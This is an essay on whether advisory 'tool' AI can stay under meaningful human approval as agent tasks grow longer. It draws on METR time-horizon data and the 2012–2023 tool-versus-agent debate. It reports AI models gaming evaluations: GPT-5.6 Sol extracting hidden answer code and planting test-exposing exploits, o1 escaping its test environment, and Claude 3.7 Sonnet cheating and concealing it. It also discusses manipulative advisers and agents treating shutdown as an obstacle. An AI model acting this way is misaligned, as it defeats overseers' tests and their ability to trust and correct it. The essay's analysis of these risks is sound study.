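# Can tool-style AI stay a tool as the tasks given to it get longer?

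## The question and the terms it needs

Tool-style AI is artificial intelligence that gives information or makes proposals while a person decides what to do. A route planner, for example, shows a route on a map, and the driver chooses whether to follow it. If the route runs down a flooded street, the driver can see the water and turn off. In current computing usage, an agent is an AI that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal someone has given it. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers could build even very advanced AI as a tool rather than an agent. This is attractive because a person decides on each proposal before it takes effect.

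The route planner is an easy case because the whole proposal fits on a screen and the driver keeps checking it against the road. Suppose instead that a company wants to move its billing records from an old database to a new one. A skilled engineer would need several days. An agent does it in eight hours and 400 actions, reading files, writing conversion scripts, testing them on copies and comparing totals. Someone could reverse 395 of these actions if they turned out wrong. In the five that can't be reversed, the agent deletes customer records it has judged to be duplicates, e-mails every customer a new account number, sends the first invoices from the new system, erases the old database, and erases the backups. These five don't look different in form from the rest, since a command that deletes a temporary file looks much like one that deletes the company's only copy of its accounts.

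The agent could show an engineer its work in several ways, as the driver is shown the route. It could present a plan at the start, but it would have to write that plan before opening any records. It could present each action as it came, which would mean one every 72 seconds for a full working day. Or it could present the finished database, but by then the old one would no longer exist. The question is whether any of these arrangements, or some mixture of them, leaves the engineer in anything like the driver's position, and it gets harder to answer as the jobs get longer.

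### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot by itself open a file or send an e-mail. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software, called a harness or scaffold. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, uses "harness" for this software and "agent" for only the model and its prompting. In common usage, "agent" means the model and harness together. That usage is better for questions of oversight because only the two together can act.

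The harness first sends the model a text containing the goal, some instructions, and a description of the outside software the model may use, such as a command line or a database. If the model's reply contains a request in the agreed format, such as a request to count the customers in a new database, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text, and sends the longer text back. If the count is 212 short of the old total, the model's next reply might be a request to list the missing customers. This repeats until the model sends a reply with no request in it, normally a report that the job is finished, or the harness reaches a limit on time or text.

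Every effect on the world therefore passes through the harness, which could always wait for a person to answer before executing a request. The company running the agent can choose how often the harness waits. The model can also cause a pause by replying with a question. This second kind of pause is less dependable because it happens only if the model produces a question, whereas a harness set to hold every deletion will do so whatever the model produces.

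Long jobs make this arrangement harder to maintain. The text grows with each round, and a model can attend to only so much of it at once. A harness may therefore summarise or discard the older parts, which Chen and colleagues describe as carrying some risk to correctness. By action 390, the agent may be working from a summary of what it did at action 20. Some harnesses also start further agents for parts of the job, and an engineer who checks on the work may then see only the first agent's account of what the others did.

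### Task horizon and running time

People can mean at least two things by a "long" task. The task horizon is how long the task would take a skilled person. Running time is how long the AI works before it stops or someone stops it. The billing job has a task horizon of several days and a running time of eight hours. Chen and colleagues instead use "horizon" for the number of steps a task requires, which is 400 for the billing job.

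These are worth keeping apart because they place different burdens on the person who is supposed to be in charge. The number of actions determines how many things that person would have to approve, and the running time determines how long they would have to stay at the desk. The task horizon roughly indicates how much work it would take a person to redo the task or check it from scratch.

Most of the published figures concern task horizon, and readers often take them for running time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, addresses this mistake in the first answer on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in one go what a programmer would write in several attempts. METR also does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics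 problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could share them out. In a long task in METR's sense, later steps make sense only in light of earlier ones. The billing job qualifies because an error in the invoices at hour six may come from how the agent converted a date at hour two.

### How METR measures the horizon

METR starts with people. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable times it falls back on estimates. It then has an agent attempt each task six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of that time, and one can write it as

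p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, b fixes how steeply success falls off, and h is the 50% time horizon: at t = h the formula gives one half. The horizon at a stricter standard is shorter. For 80% success it is h divided by 4^(1/b), so that if b were 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of only ten.

An agent's 50% success rate at its horizon is an average across tasks, and its reliability varies from one task to another. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Task lengths are based on how long professionals take without prior context, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the company's billing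 system, for example, would be quicker.

On 20 November, METR published its newest estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a task set that includes much longer tasks than before. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information as reporting that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the length had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years.

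The level of the time horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. Faisal notes that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, described confidence intervals that were often a factor of two in both directions for the older set, which had about 230 tasks and none above 30 hours. If the same held for the new figure, "a work week" could mean anything from 20 to 80 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the older data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Even the steady doubling is a little deceptive. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AIs with a more flexible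 curve and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for an AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten.

One of METR's estimates bears more directly on oversight. In June 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, counting cheating as failure. In one task the model had extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in another it had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. If such attempts are counted as successes, the estimate rises beyond 270 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is outside the range where METR trusts its own test. The automatic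 score alone could not distinguish cheating from legitimate success, so METR flags suspicious runs with software and by hand, and several people then review them. An engineer who checked only whether the new billing totals matched the old ones could miss cheating in the same way.

### What agents finish on real work

METR built its original tasks to be self-contained, with success a computer can check. Work inside a company is seldom like that, and agents do less well on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks from its own staff without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of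 tasks* (2026) cautions that the mix of tasks changed over that period, so some of the gain may come from researchers having learned what to delegate.

The commentator Ramez Naam emphasizes this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He extrapolates through a separate index of model ability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the direction is harder to dispute. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when the scoring is holistic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, and the staff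 considered none of them useful.

The billing job is somewhere in between. A program can check much of it, such as whether the totals agree, but it takes judgement to decide whether two customers with the same name and different addresses are one customer. An agent of late 2026 might well finish the job, but it would be rash to count on that.

People still do a lot of steering, too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that, in roughly the first half of the year, more than half of the *successful* four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. So at that length, human help was often what got the work done, apart from any question of safety.

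### Kinds of check-in

A check-in is any point where the work waits for, or is shown to, a person who can change or stop it. The loop allows several kinds of check-in.

In plan approval, a person approves a whole plan before work begins, which is the closest equivalent to checking a route on a map. For the billing job, the plan might be to copy the records, convert them, compare totals, switch over, and erase the old database. An engineer can judge that in a few minutes. But the plan will not mention the 212 missing customers, because the agent has not yet found them, and what it does about them may be the most consequential decision of the day.

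A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve a single action before the harness runs it. A company could have 400 of these prompts or only five, but to have only five, someone must first work out which actions are irreversible. Some companies leave the decision to software, often another AI model. Automated approval may catch dangerous actions, but it is not a check-in, because no person sees the request.

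Review of finished work suits programming well when the agent has been working on a copy, because rejecting the result then wastes only the time spent. It is a poor fit for the billing job, because a reviewer who finds the mistake after the e-mails have been sent and the backups permanently deleted can only start repairing the damage.

Interruption means that a person stops an agent while it is running. The agent continues unless someone intervenes, whereas a permission prompt halts the work until someone answers. Interruption therefore depends on someone watching who knows what trouble would look like. That is hard for researchers at OpenAI, where in October agents ran for a total of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day.

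An agent may also stop and ask without a rule requiring it to. The Rundown AI describes a case from Anthropic in which the company's model Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. This single check-in came at the step that mattered, but its value as a check depends on what the engineer knew about the repair by then.

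### Two ways to stop being a tool

A route planner could stop being a tool because someone altered it, for instance by connecting it to the steering. The agent in the billing job changes in this way if the company sets the harness to run every request without waiting for approval. The agent might also change less visibly, if training it to finish long tasks gave it aims of its own and it began choosing what to show the engineer based on what would get approved. Both are changes in the machine, so checking for them means examining how its developers trained it and what the harness lets through.

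The other way leaves the machine unchanged. The driver stops watching the road and just follows the spoken directions. In the billing job, the engineer still answers the prompts, but after 300 harmless requests she has stopped reading them, or she reads them but can't tell whether the records in this batch really are duplicates. Her part in the work has become nominal. An auditor who read the log afterwards would find 400 approvals under her name, but couldn't tell from them whether she had decided anything.

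## What makes an AI a tool, and which definitions survive long tasks

Karnofsky made his proposal in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its staff feared that a very capable AI pursuing the wrong goal would be a catastrophe, and they wanted to work out in advance how to give it the right one. In the part a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), he objected that they had assumed such an AI would be an agent.

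### Display or execute

His definition compares two programs, an agent and a tool. Both calculate which action, A, would maximise a quantity, P, given a set of data, D. The agent then executes A, while the tool gives a person a user-friendly summary of the calculation, which covers what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also give a high P.

His main example was Google Maps. As he understood it, the program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings, look at another route, or ignore all of the routes. Neither step of the tool's program instructs it to make P large in the world, so he saw no reason to expect trickery from it. It might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but that would be an ordinary fault.

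He also wrote that tools ought to be "our default picture of how AGI will work", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI that can do most of what people can. Practically all existing software could run as a tool. For example, IBM's Watson spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its top candidate answers with a score for each. Wherever programmers can separate the step that calculates from the step that executes, they can replace the second step with a display. He suspected, though without much confidence, that intelligence always has these separable steps.

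The definition fixes the data set D, which matters a great deal for long tasks. Some critics told Karnofsky that an AI would need to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is already a kind of acting. He answered that a tool would work with the data it had, perhaps with a few safe, pre-arranged ways of getting more, and would otherwise recommend that somebody collect more. That works for planning a route. In the billing job, though, the agent discovers much of what it needs to know along the way, such as the 212 missing customers. To stay within the definition, the company would have to rerun the tool after every result, 400 times in all, or have the tool work out beforehand what to do about every possible result. With just ten yes-or-no discoveries, there would be 1,024 combinations to plan for.

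### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012). The first of his four points was that a safe tool would take much the same work as a safe agent, because both need a model of the world, a way of finding good plans, and some representation of what the user wants. The institute's research would therefore be useful whichever kind people built.

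Yudkowsky's second point was that "just show me the plan" leaves out most of the difficulty. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome, and reports the action with the highest score, but no program could go through every action for a general problem. Yudkowsky compared this to the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but it took researchers about 30 years to establish that some positions need 20 moves and to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. The plan the tool reports therefore depends on which plans its search finds easily, as well as on P.

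Reporting the plan is hard too. The full reason for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of positions. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might have no way to confirm that the protein would fold as the AI had predicted. After taking a dozen such answers on faith, the designers might require that the user understand the plan. But then the AI would be choosing its words for their effect on the reader, which can go wrong. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and takes his own life, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

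Yudkowsky's third point concerned the forecast. Tool AI had not seemed the obvious solution to pioneers of the field such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, and most software doesn't work that way. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix without a person's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People tend to think of software as something that shows them information because that is the part they see. Designers include a person where the person's advice is worth the trouble of getting it, and Yudkowsky thought that more often than not it isn't.

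He concluded that the world needs full-time specialists to judge such designs. He mentioned in passing that such a specialist would have to understand exactly what people gain when a human has to approve an AI's plan. He wrote that he had thought about this a good deal but had not got far in stating it precisely. For long tasks, this is the most important admission in the exchange, because Karnofsky had no precise account of it either.

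Karnofsky gave a more careful version in the comments. His example was AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that no real computer could run in full. Such a program could calculate its best policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation. A fixed procedure that was not maximising anything would then print the policy and answer questions about it. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, carry out the policy by other means, and automate more only after this had worked reliably. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could interpret AIXI's workings well enough to print them in a readable form, and that it could maximise only features of its own inputs, not features of the outside world. The fixed printing procedure is still a good answer to the case of the patient, since it gives the program no reason to choose its words for their effect, but it is a much weaker answer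 to the case of the cancer protein.

### How the forecast turned out

By 2016 Karnofsky had lost confidence in his forecast. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he recalled thinking that the distinction might explain why so few AI experts shared the institute's fears. As he got to know the field, he found that most of them did not have this argument in mind. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, might make an effective agent much quicker and easier to build than an effective tool. Both reinforcement learning and deep learning, which uses large neural networks, also made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answers. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but he now saw a greater risk that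 it would prove infeasible.

Then chatbots arrived, and for a while the forecast looked better. In April 2023 somebody asked on two internet forums how it had held up. On the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one commenter thought both men "fairly wrong", because AI had become far more general than the tool camp expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Another was sure that developers were heading for agents unless they coordinated to avoid it. This commenter would admit to having been very wrong if the leading systems of 2028 were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series of actions without people. The agents METR now measures can already take such series of actions, so that part of the test was settled well before the deadline. On LessWrong, in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a commenter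 gave Karnofsky credit for half-foreseeing generative AI, but thought the writer Gwern was winning with his prediction that autonomous agents would be worth more economically.

Karnofsky's forecast about defaults held up well for chatbots but badly for the systems that followed. His claim about separability has lasted better. In the billing job, the company can set the harness either to display each request to the engineer or to execute it. But on a job of 400 actions, the company has a strong reason to choose execution, and displaying the requests may not help much even if it chooses to do so.

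### Four readings of "tool"

People who call an AI a tool may mean any of four properties, and they often don't distinguish between them. For example, LessWrong's *Tool AI* entry contrasts a tool with an agent that has "its own action and goal-seeking behavior", which combines two contrasts, one about action and one about goal-seeking.

Under the *output-only* definition, a tool gives people information and does nothing else. Under the *approval* definition, it may act, but a person approves each action first. Under the *request-only* definition, it has no goals beyond what someone has just asked for. Under the *bounded-job* definition, it does a limited piece of work and stops.

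A tool in any of these senses is easy to confuse with an oracle, the usual name in this literature for an AI that answers questions. In the discussions Karnofsky had read, an oracle was either an agent that people had confined or an agent whose goal was to answer well. Such a system counts as a tool under the output-only reading, because it produces nothing but answers. An oracle that only answers also counts as one under the approval reading, because it leaves every action to people, as the route planner does. The request-only reading captures the difference Karnofsky cared about. An oracle that aims to answer questions well in general has a reason to influence which questions people ask later, whereas a request-only tool has no goal beyond the current question. Under the bounded-job reading, an oracle is a tool if it halts after answering, but not if it keeps working between questions.

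The table applies the four readings to the same five cases. In the last case, an AI has written a 300-page plan that nobody can check.

| Case | Output-only | Approval | Request-only | Bounded-job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Yes | Yes, since the driver does everything | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless taxi | No | No | Yes, if it works as designed | Yes, for each trip |
| Billing job, 400 approvals | No | Yes | Depends on the agent's training | Yes |
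| Billing job, one plan approval | No | No | Depends on the agent's training | Yes |
| 300-page plan | Yes | Yes, if people carry out every step | Depends on the AI's training | Yes, for the writing |
| *Effect of longer tasks* | Leave it alone, but it protects people less | Strain it, and break it once one approval covers many actions | Strain it | Leave it alone, if someone sets the limits |

### When the output is too long to check

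Suppose the company decides against an agent and instead asks an AI for a complete plan for the billing job, covering everything that might go wrong. The plan is 300 pages long. Nobody on the staff can follow the reasoning, but it looks competent, so two engineers spend two weeks typing in the commands. The output-only reading still applies to this longer task, because the AI has only output information, just as it does when it gives a route. But the engineers are now doing what the harness would have done. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum dismissed the distinction for this reason, arguing that if an AI makes better plans than people do, it hardly matters who carries them out. That seems about right for the 300-page plan, but it goes too far for the route planner, because the driver can see the flooded street.

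Karnofsky's own definition is stricter than the output-only reading, since it includes a user-friendly summary. For a 300-page plan, the AI could add a two-page explanation. In *Tools versus agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2012) argued that the ability to summarise is "nearly the entirety of the problem", because people would be judging the summary and would have to trust that it matched the plan. They couldn't pick the best of several summaries by reading them, since they wouldn't know what each was a summary of. Training on small problems wouldn't guarantee accurate summaries of large ones. That leaves spot checks, which he thought better than nothing. If three of the 300 pages contained a harmful step, an engineer who studied ten pages at random would have about a one-in-ten chance of even seeing one of them.

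A summary can also be slanted as well as incomplete. The engineer Eric Drexler offered a way to remove the incentive for this. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, distinguished advice that aims at a result from advice that aims at a result *given that the client follows it*. One can write the difference out. Let q be the probability that the client follows the advice, V the value of the outcome if so, and V₀ the value if not. An adviser of the first kind maximises

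qV + (1 − q)V₀

and can raise this by raising q, in other words by persuasion. An adviser of the second kind maximises V alone, and gains nothing by persuading anybody. Say that a thorough migration is worth 10 and half of clients would agree to it, while a quick one is worth 6 and nine in ten would agree, and doing nothing is worth 0. The first adviser scores 5 for the thorough plan and 5.4 for the quick one, so it recommends the quick one, or else exaggerates the merits of the thorough one. The second simply recommends the thorough one.

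For a long plan, it matters whether "follows" means that the client starts the plan or carries out every step. If the client only has to start, a plan that people would abandon halfway still scores badly, and the adviser gains by proposing plans that nobody can stop or would want to stop. Armstrong had worried about this, pointing out that a plan to kill people one after another would be useless to a tool because people would give up on it after the second death. The plans that score well are therefore those that people never interrupt. Drexler's method removes that pressure only if it assumes that the client carries out every step. Drexler also warned that developers competing for users may end up with seductive advisers anyway. Even an honest adviser can write 300 pages that no one can check.

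### Would a tool's best plan be to become an agent?

Two years later, *Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014) made a more pointed argument. It considers a tool that is asked for the best plan to reach some goal with its owner's resources. The best plan will use those resources as effectively as possible, and they include the AI itself, which may well be the most capable of them. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the AI, the better this plan looks. The plan need not propose this explicitly. It might turn the AI into an agent as a side effect, include copying the AI's software into an agent, or lead people to keep consulting the AI and always do what it recommends.

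A commenter objected that a tool does nothing by default, and that if someone tells it to do a particular thing and stop, it won't create other agents to go on doing it. The commenter compared this to Google Maps, which doesn't give directions to Timbuktu to someone who asked for Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't prevent the plan from being "make me an agent". Such an instruction stops the calculation without limiting what happens afterwards.

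He is right about that, but there is a deeper objection to the word "want" in his title. If the tool merely lists the plans that score highest, "run me as an agent" may well appear openly at the top, and a person can turn it down. It could reach the top in disguise only if the AI chose what to show people based on what they would then do, and an AI that does this is already an agent whose actions are sentences. A commenter on Armstrong's earlier post said the difference lies in P. The AI is weighing the consequences of its own output if a plan's score depends on how people react to seeing it, but not if the score depends only on what would happen if people carried the plan out.

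So the argument shows that an honest tool could give people good reasons to stop using it as a tool, not that it would turn into an agent by itself. Chatbots have more or less begun to give people such reasons. Someone who asks one in late 2026 how to move several days' worth of billing records may well get the sensible, honest advice that an agent with access to both databases would be quickest.

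### An AI built only to explain

The most ambitious current defence of non-agentic AI is *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a research plan for a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. If an engineer asked whether two customer records belonged to the same person, it might put the chance at 85% and give its reasons, and she could then ask for the reasons behind those.

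Much of the plan aims to prevent the system from developing agency. Developers would fix the training objective independently of anything the system does in the world. They would also design the objective to have a single best solution, so that more computing power brings the system closer to the right probabilities. The system can also make its predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect on events. This last measure solves the problem in Yudkowsky's example, where a patient dies only because he hears a prediction of his death. In the imagined world he never hears the prediction, so it would be false and the system would have no grounds for making it.

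If Scientist AI works, it will be a much better output-only tool than Karnofsky could describe in 2012, because there are specific reasons to expect unbiased answers from it and people can explore its explanations in as much detail as they like. It could help scientists a great deal without operating their equipment. But tasks like moving the billing records require action, and for those Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail around an ordinary agent. It would estimate the probability that each proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit chosen by people.

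A guardrail like this is automated approval. Longer tasks also make its limit harder to choose. Suppose the limit is one in a thousand, and each of the agent's 400 actions carries that much risk, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does harm is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%. To keep the risk of the whole job to one in a thousand, the limit for each action would have to be about one in 400,000, and the estimates would have to be accurate at that scale. Most of the 400 actions are much safer than this, so the real chance of harm would be lower. The same estimates might be more useful if the engineer could see them. A 15% chance that a pair of "duplicates" was really two people would help her decide whether to approve the action. Another safeguard the paper mentions, limiting how far ahead an agent can plan, would rule out many long tasks.

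### One approval for each action, or one for all of them

Of the four readings, only approval requires a person to decide anything once the machine can act for itself, which is why longer tasks strain it. If the billing job took 4,000 actions in the same eight hours, the engineer would have about seven seconds for each instead of 72. The arrangement would still satisfy the approval reading, because no action would run without her approval, but it would be hard to believe that she was making 4,000 decisions.

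If one plan approval replaces the 400 prompts, the reading no longer holds at all. She approves a five-line plan in the morning, and by evening the harness has run hundreds of actions she never saw.

Karnofsky had foreseen a gentler way to relax approval, at least for collecting data, in which people stop reviewing certain steps once experience has shown that they work as intended. This is reasonable for reading files and running tests on copies, which make up most of the billing job. It is risky for the rest, because hundreds of harmless file reads are little evidence about whether the agent can be trusted to erase the backups. As a compromise, the engineer could approve only the five irreversible actions, but the approval reading would then depend on how well a person or a program identifies them.

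Drexler instead drew the line between tactical and strategic decisions. He expected people to hand over tactical decisions where speed is critical, as in missile guidance and financial trading, and to keep strategic ones, where the stakes are higher and there is time to think. An AI good enough to make an excellent strategic decision could just as well suggest excellent options. In the billing job, choosing a new database is strategic by this standard, and the company's managers will surely do it themselves. Deleting the duplicates is harder to classify. It should be left to a person because there is no hurry and a mistake would be permanent, but it comes up among hundreds of routine steps and looks like one of them.

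### A limited job that ends

Drexler's larger aim was to describe advanced AI without assuming agents. He pictured a growing collection of AI services, each doing a particular kind of task, with some developing new services. Together they could do everything people might want from a general AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a typical service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His favourite example is translation. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task ends when it has translated the text, and nothing in that task requires it to gather resources or protect itself. A year earlier, in a 2018 EA Global talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described the AI systems of the time as doing roughly what somebody supposedly wants within limits of time and resources.

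This reading is broad enough to include the taxi, one trip at a time, and the billing agent, however many approvals the company requires. Drexler intended that, since he counted stable agents with a definite task as services. The reading still applies to longer tasks as long as someone sets the limits, whether the limit is eight hours or 40.

But time and resources are easier to limit than results. An agent that must stop at 5.00 can erase the last backup at 4.55 and still stay within its time limit. Of Drexler's three bounds, only the first, on results, would help here, and to set it the company would need to write down in advance which results it could not accept. Stopping partway through a long job can also do damage. A route planner can stop at any moment without harm, but if the billing agent reaches its time limit halfway through the switch-over, it leaves some customers in one system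 and some in the other, and the company may wish it had let the agent carry on.

### No goals beyond the request

A driverless taxi steers, brakes and picks its own lane, yet on the request-only reading it is a tool, because it only takes the passenger to the address. Commenters on Armstrong's 2014 post differed on similar cases. One firmly classed a driverless car as an agent. Another refused to call a robot vacuum cleaner an agent, though it also moves around without asking anyone. The second commenter then imagined a robot that travels the world treating the sick. It would not seem like an agent as long as it kept to medicine, but it would begin to if it started setting up clean-water programmes. The first commenter seems to have been considering who acts, and the second whose goals the action serves.

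The education researcher Anoush Margaryan would also call the taxi a tool, but for a different reason. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who had called AI the first technology that is an agent. Margaryan defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, and can reflect on and regulate its own conduct. She holds that machines currently can't do this. She also quotes critics of the idea that people and AI "collaborate", who argue that collaborators must be capable of comparable moral responsibility. If machines can't bear responsibility, it must stay with people, and then the billing agent is a tool at any task length and under any settings.

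This is a useful answer to anyone who blames the software for the missing customers. "Forethought" is debatable, since an agent that revises its plan on finding 212 records missing is doing something at least similar, but Margaryan's argument depends only on the richer human kind. However, it doesn't give the engineer a way to prevent the deletion. Margaryan's claim about control is normative. She says that AI should remain firmly under human control and that people should take care not to become too dependent on it, but an engineer can be fully responsible for an eight-hour run without having any practical way to follow it.

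Longer tasks cause a different problem for the request-only reading. "Take me to the airport" settles nearly everything the taxi has to do, but "Move the billing records" leaves open whether two customers with the same name are one person, how long to keep the old backups, and whether finishing tonight matters more than checking again tomorrow. The agent has to set smaller goals of its own to make progress, and each will serve the request on some interpretation of it. Even for the medical robot, providing clean water could be interpreted as medical care. Whether an agent keeps trying to work out what the engineer wants or begins to pursue something else depends on how training has shaped it. After a few hundred steps, it may be very hard to tell from the log which it was doing, and her approvals won't settle the question.

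## Whether finishing long tasks requires goals of its own

An agent that finishes an eight-hour job full of surprises must, in some sense, keep track of what it is trying to achieve. In 2023 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that this is already a kind of wanting, and that nobody should expect an AI to be able to finish such jobs without it. If he is right, longer tasks will make it harder for an AI to be a tool in the request-only sense, with no goals beyond what someone has just asked for, even if people have to approve its actions along the way.

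Some people had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything much, and asked when those who had predicted agents would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, and that not wanting much and being bad at long tasks were more or less the same fact.

### The argument in steps

Here, a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, fetched apples from the pantry and plugged itself in.

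1. Long tasks in the real world meet obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system gets past such obstacles reliably only if it keeps steering back towards some target.
3. Training a system to finish long tasks therefore gives it a disposition to steer back towards targets, which is wanting in the behavioural sense.
4. The target need not be the one its developers trained it on, or the one its user asked for.

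Soares admitted that he gave even less argument for step 4 than for the other steps. His example was evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who want good meals and admiring friends, and who invented contraception. Most of the danger comes from this step. A system that works around obstacles is useful when it is doing what the engineer asked, but if it pursues something else, it could treat her attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

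*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument in terms of drive and initiative: AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective, and longer tasks call for more initiative. By 2025, OpenAI's o1 had broken out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cheated on programming problems and, according to users, sometimes hidden it. Nobody had asked for the cheating, but training rewards any cheating that developers fail to catch. These cases are good evidence of persistence. They support step 4 only in a narrow way, because the cheating model's goal of passing the tests was different from, but close to, its user's goal of getting a working program.

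### Testing the steps

The 212 missing customers in the billing job support step 1. Planning for every possible discovery isn't practical either, and Soares has pointed out that even a chess program can't list all its moves at the start of the game. But step 1 is really about messy work, and a task can be long without being surprising. Soares had given the example of a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputed much of the argument, pointed out that an author could decide what will happen, write it down, and then plant the hints.

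Chess is also a good test of step 2. A chess program recovers from whatever its opponent plays, and Soares counted this as a limited kind of wanting. One commenter replied that the program would do nothing to stop somebody from tipping over the board. So a system can be extremely persistent within a task without acting on anything outside it. The billing agent might try 20 ways of finding the missing customers and still stop as soon as the engineer tells it to.

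Another objection to step 2 is that the persistence comes from the harness, not the model. The harness resends the goal in every round, so the model only has to decide what to do next. Christiano argued that a model that is good at finding the best way to achieve one thing can be just as good at finding the best way to achieve another, so people can change what it "wants" by changing the prompt. On this view, the goal is a line of text in the harness that an engineer can edit. A defender of Soares can reply that we should consider the system as a whole. A company that puts a model with no goals into a harness that has one has built a system with a goal, and that system deletes the customer records. That is true, but people can read and rewrite this goal, which makes it much less alarming than one they can't.

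Christiano's main complaint was that the argument switches between two meanings of "want". Everyone agrees that an agent pursues what its prompt asks for and adapts when something gets in the way. But the conclusion that it will undermine tests and safety measures requires it to have preferences that persist when the prompt changes and that people can't choose or inspect. One of Soares's defenders answered that whether an agent has wants is a separate question from whether people can see and control them, and that the second question depends largely on whether the reasoning that models write out stays faithful to what they are doing. This is a fair answer, but the conclusion that the agent will undermine safety measures still depends on step 4.

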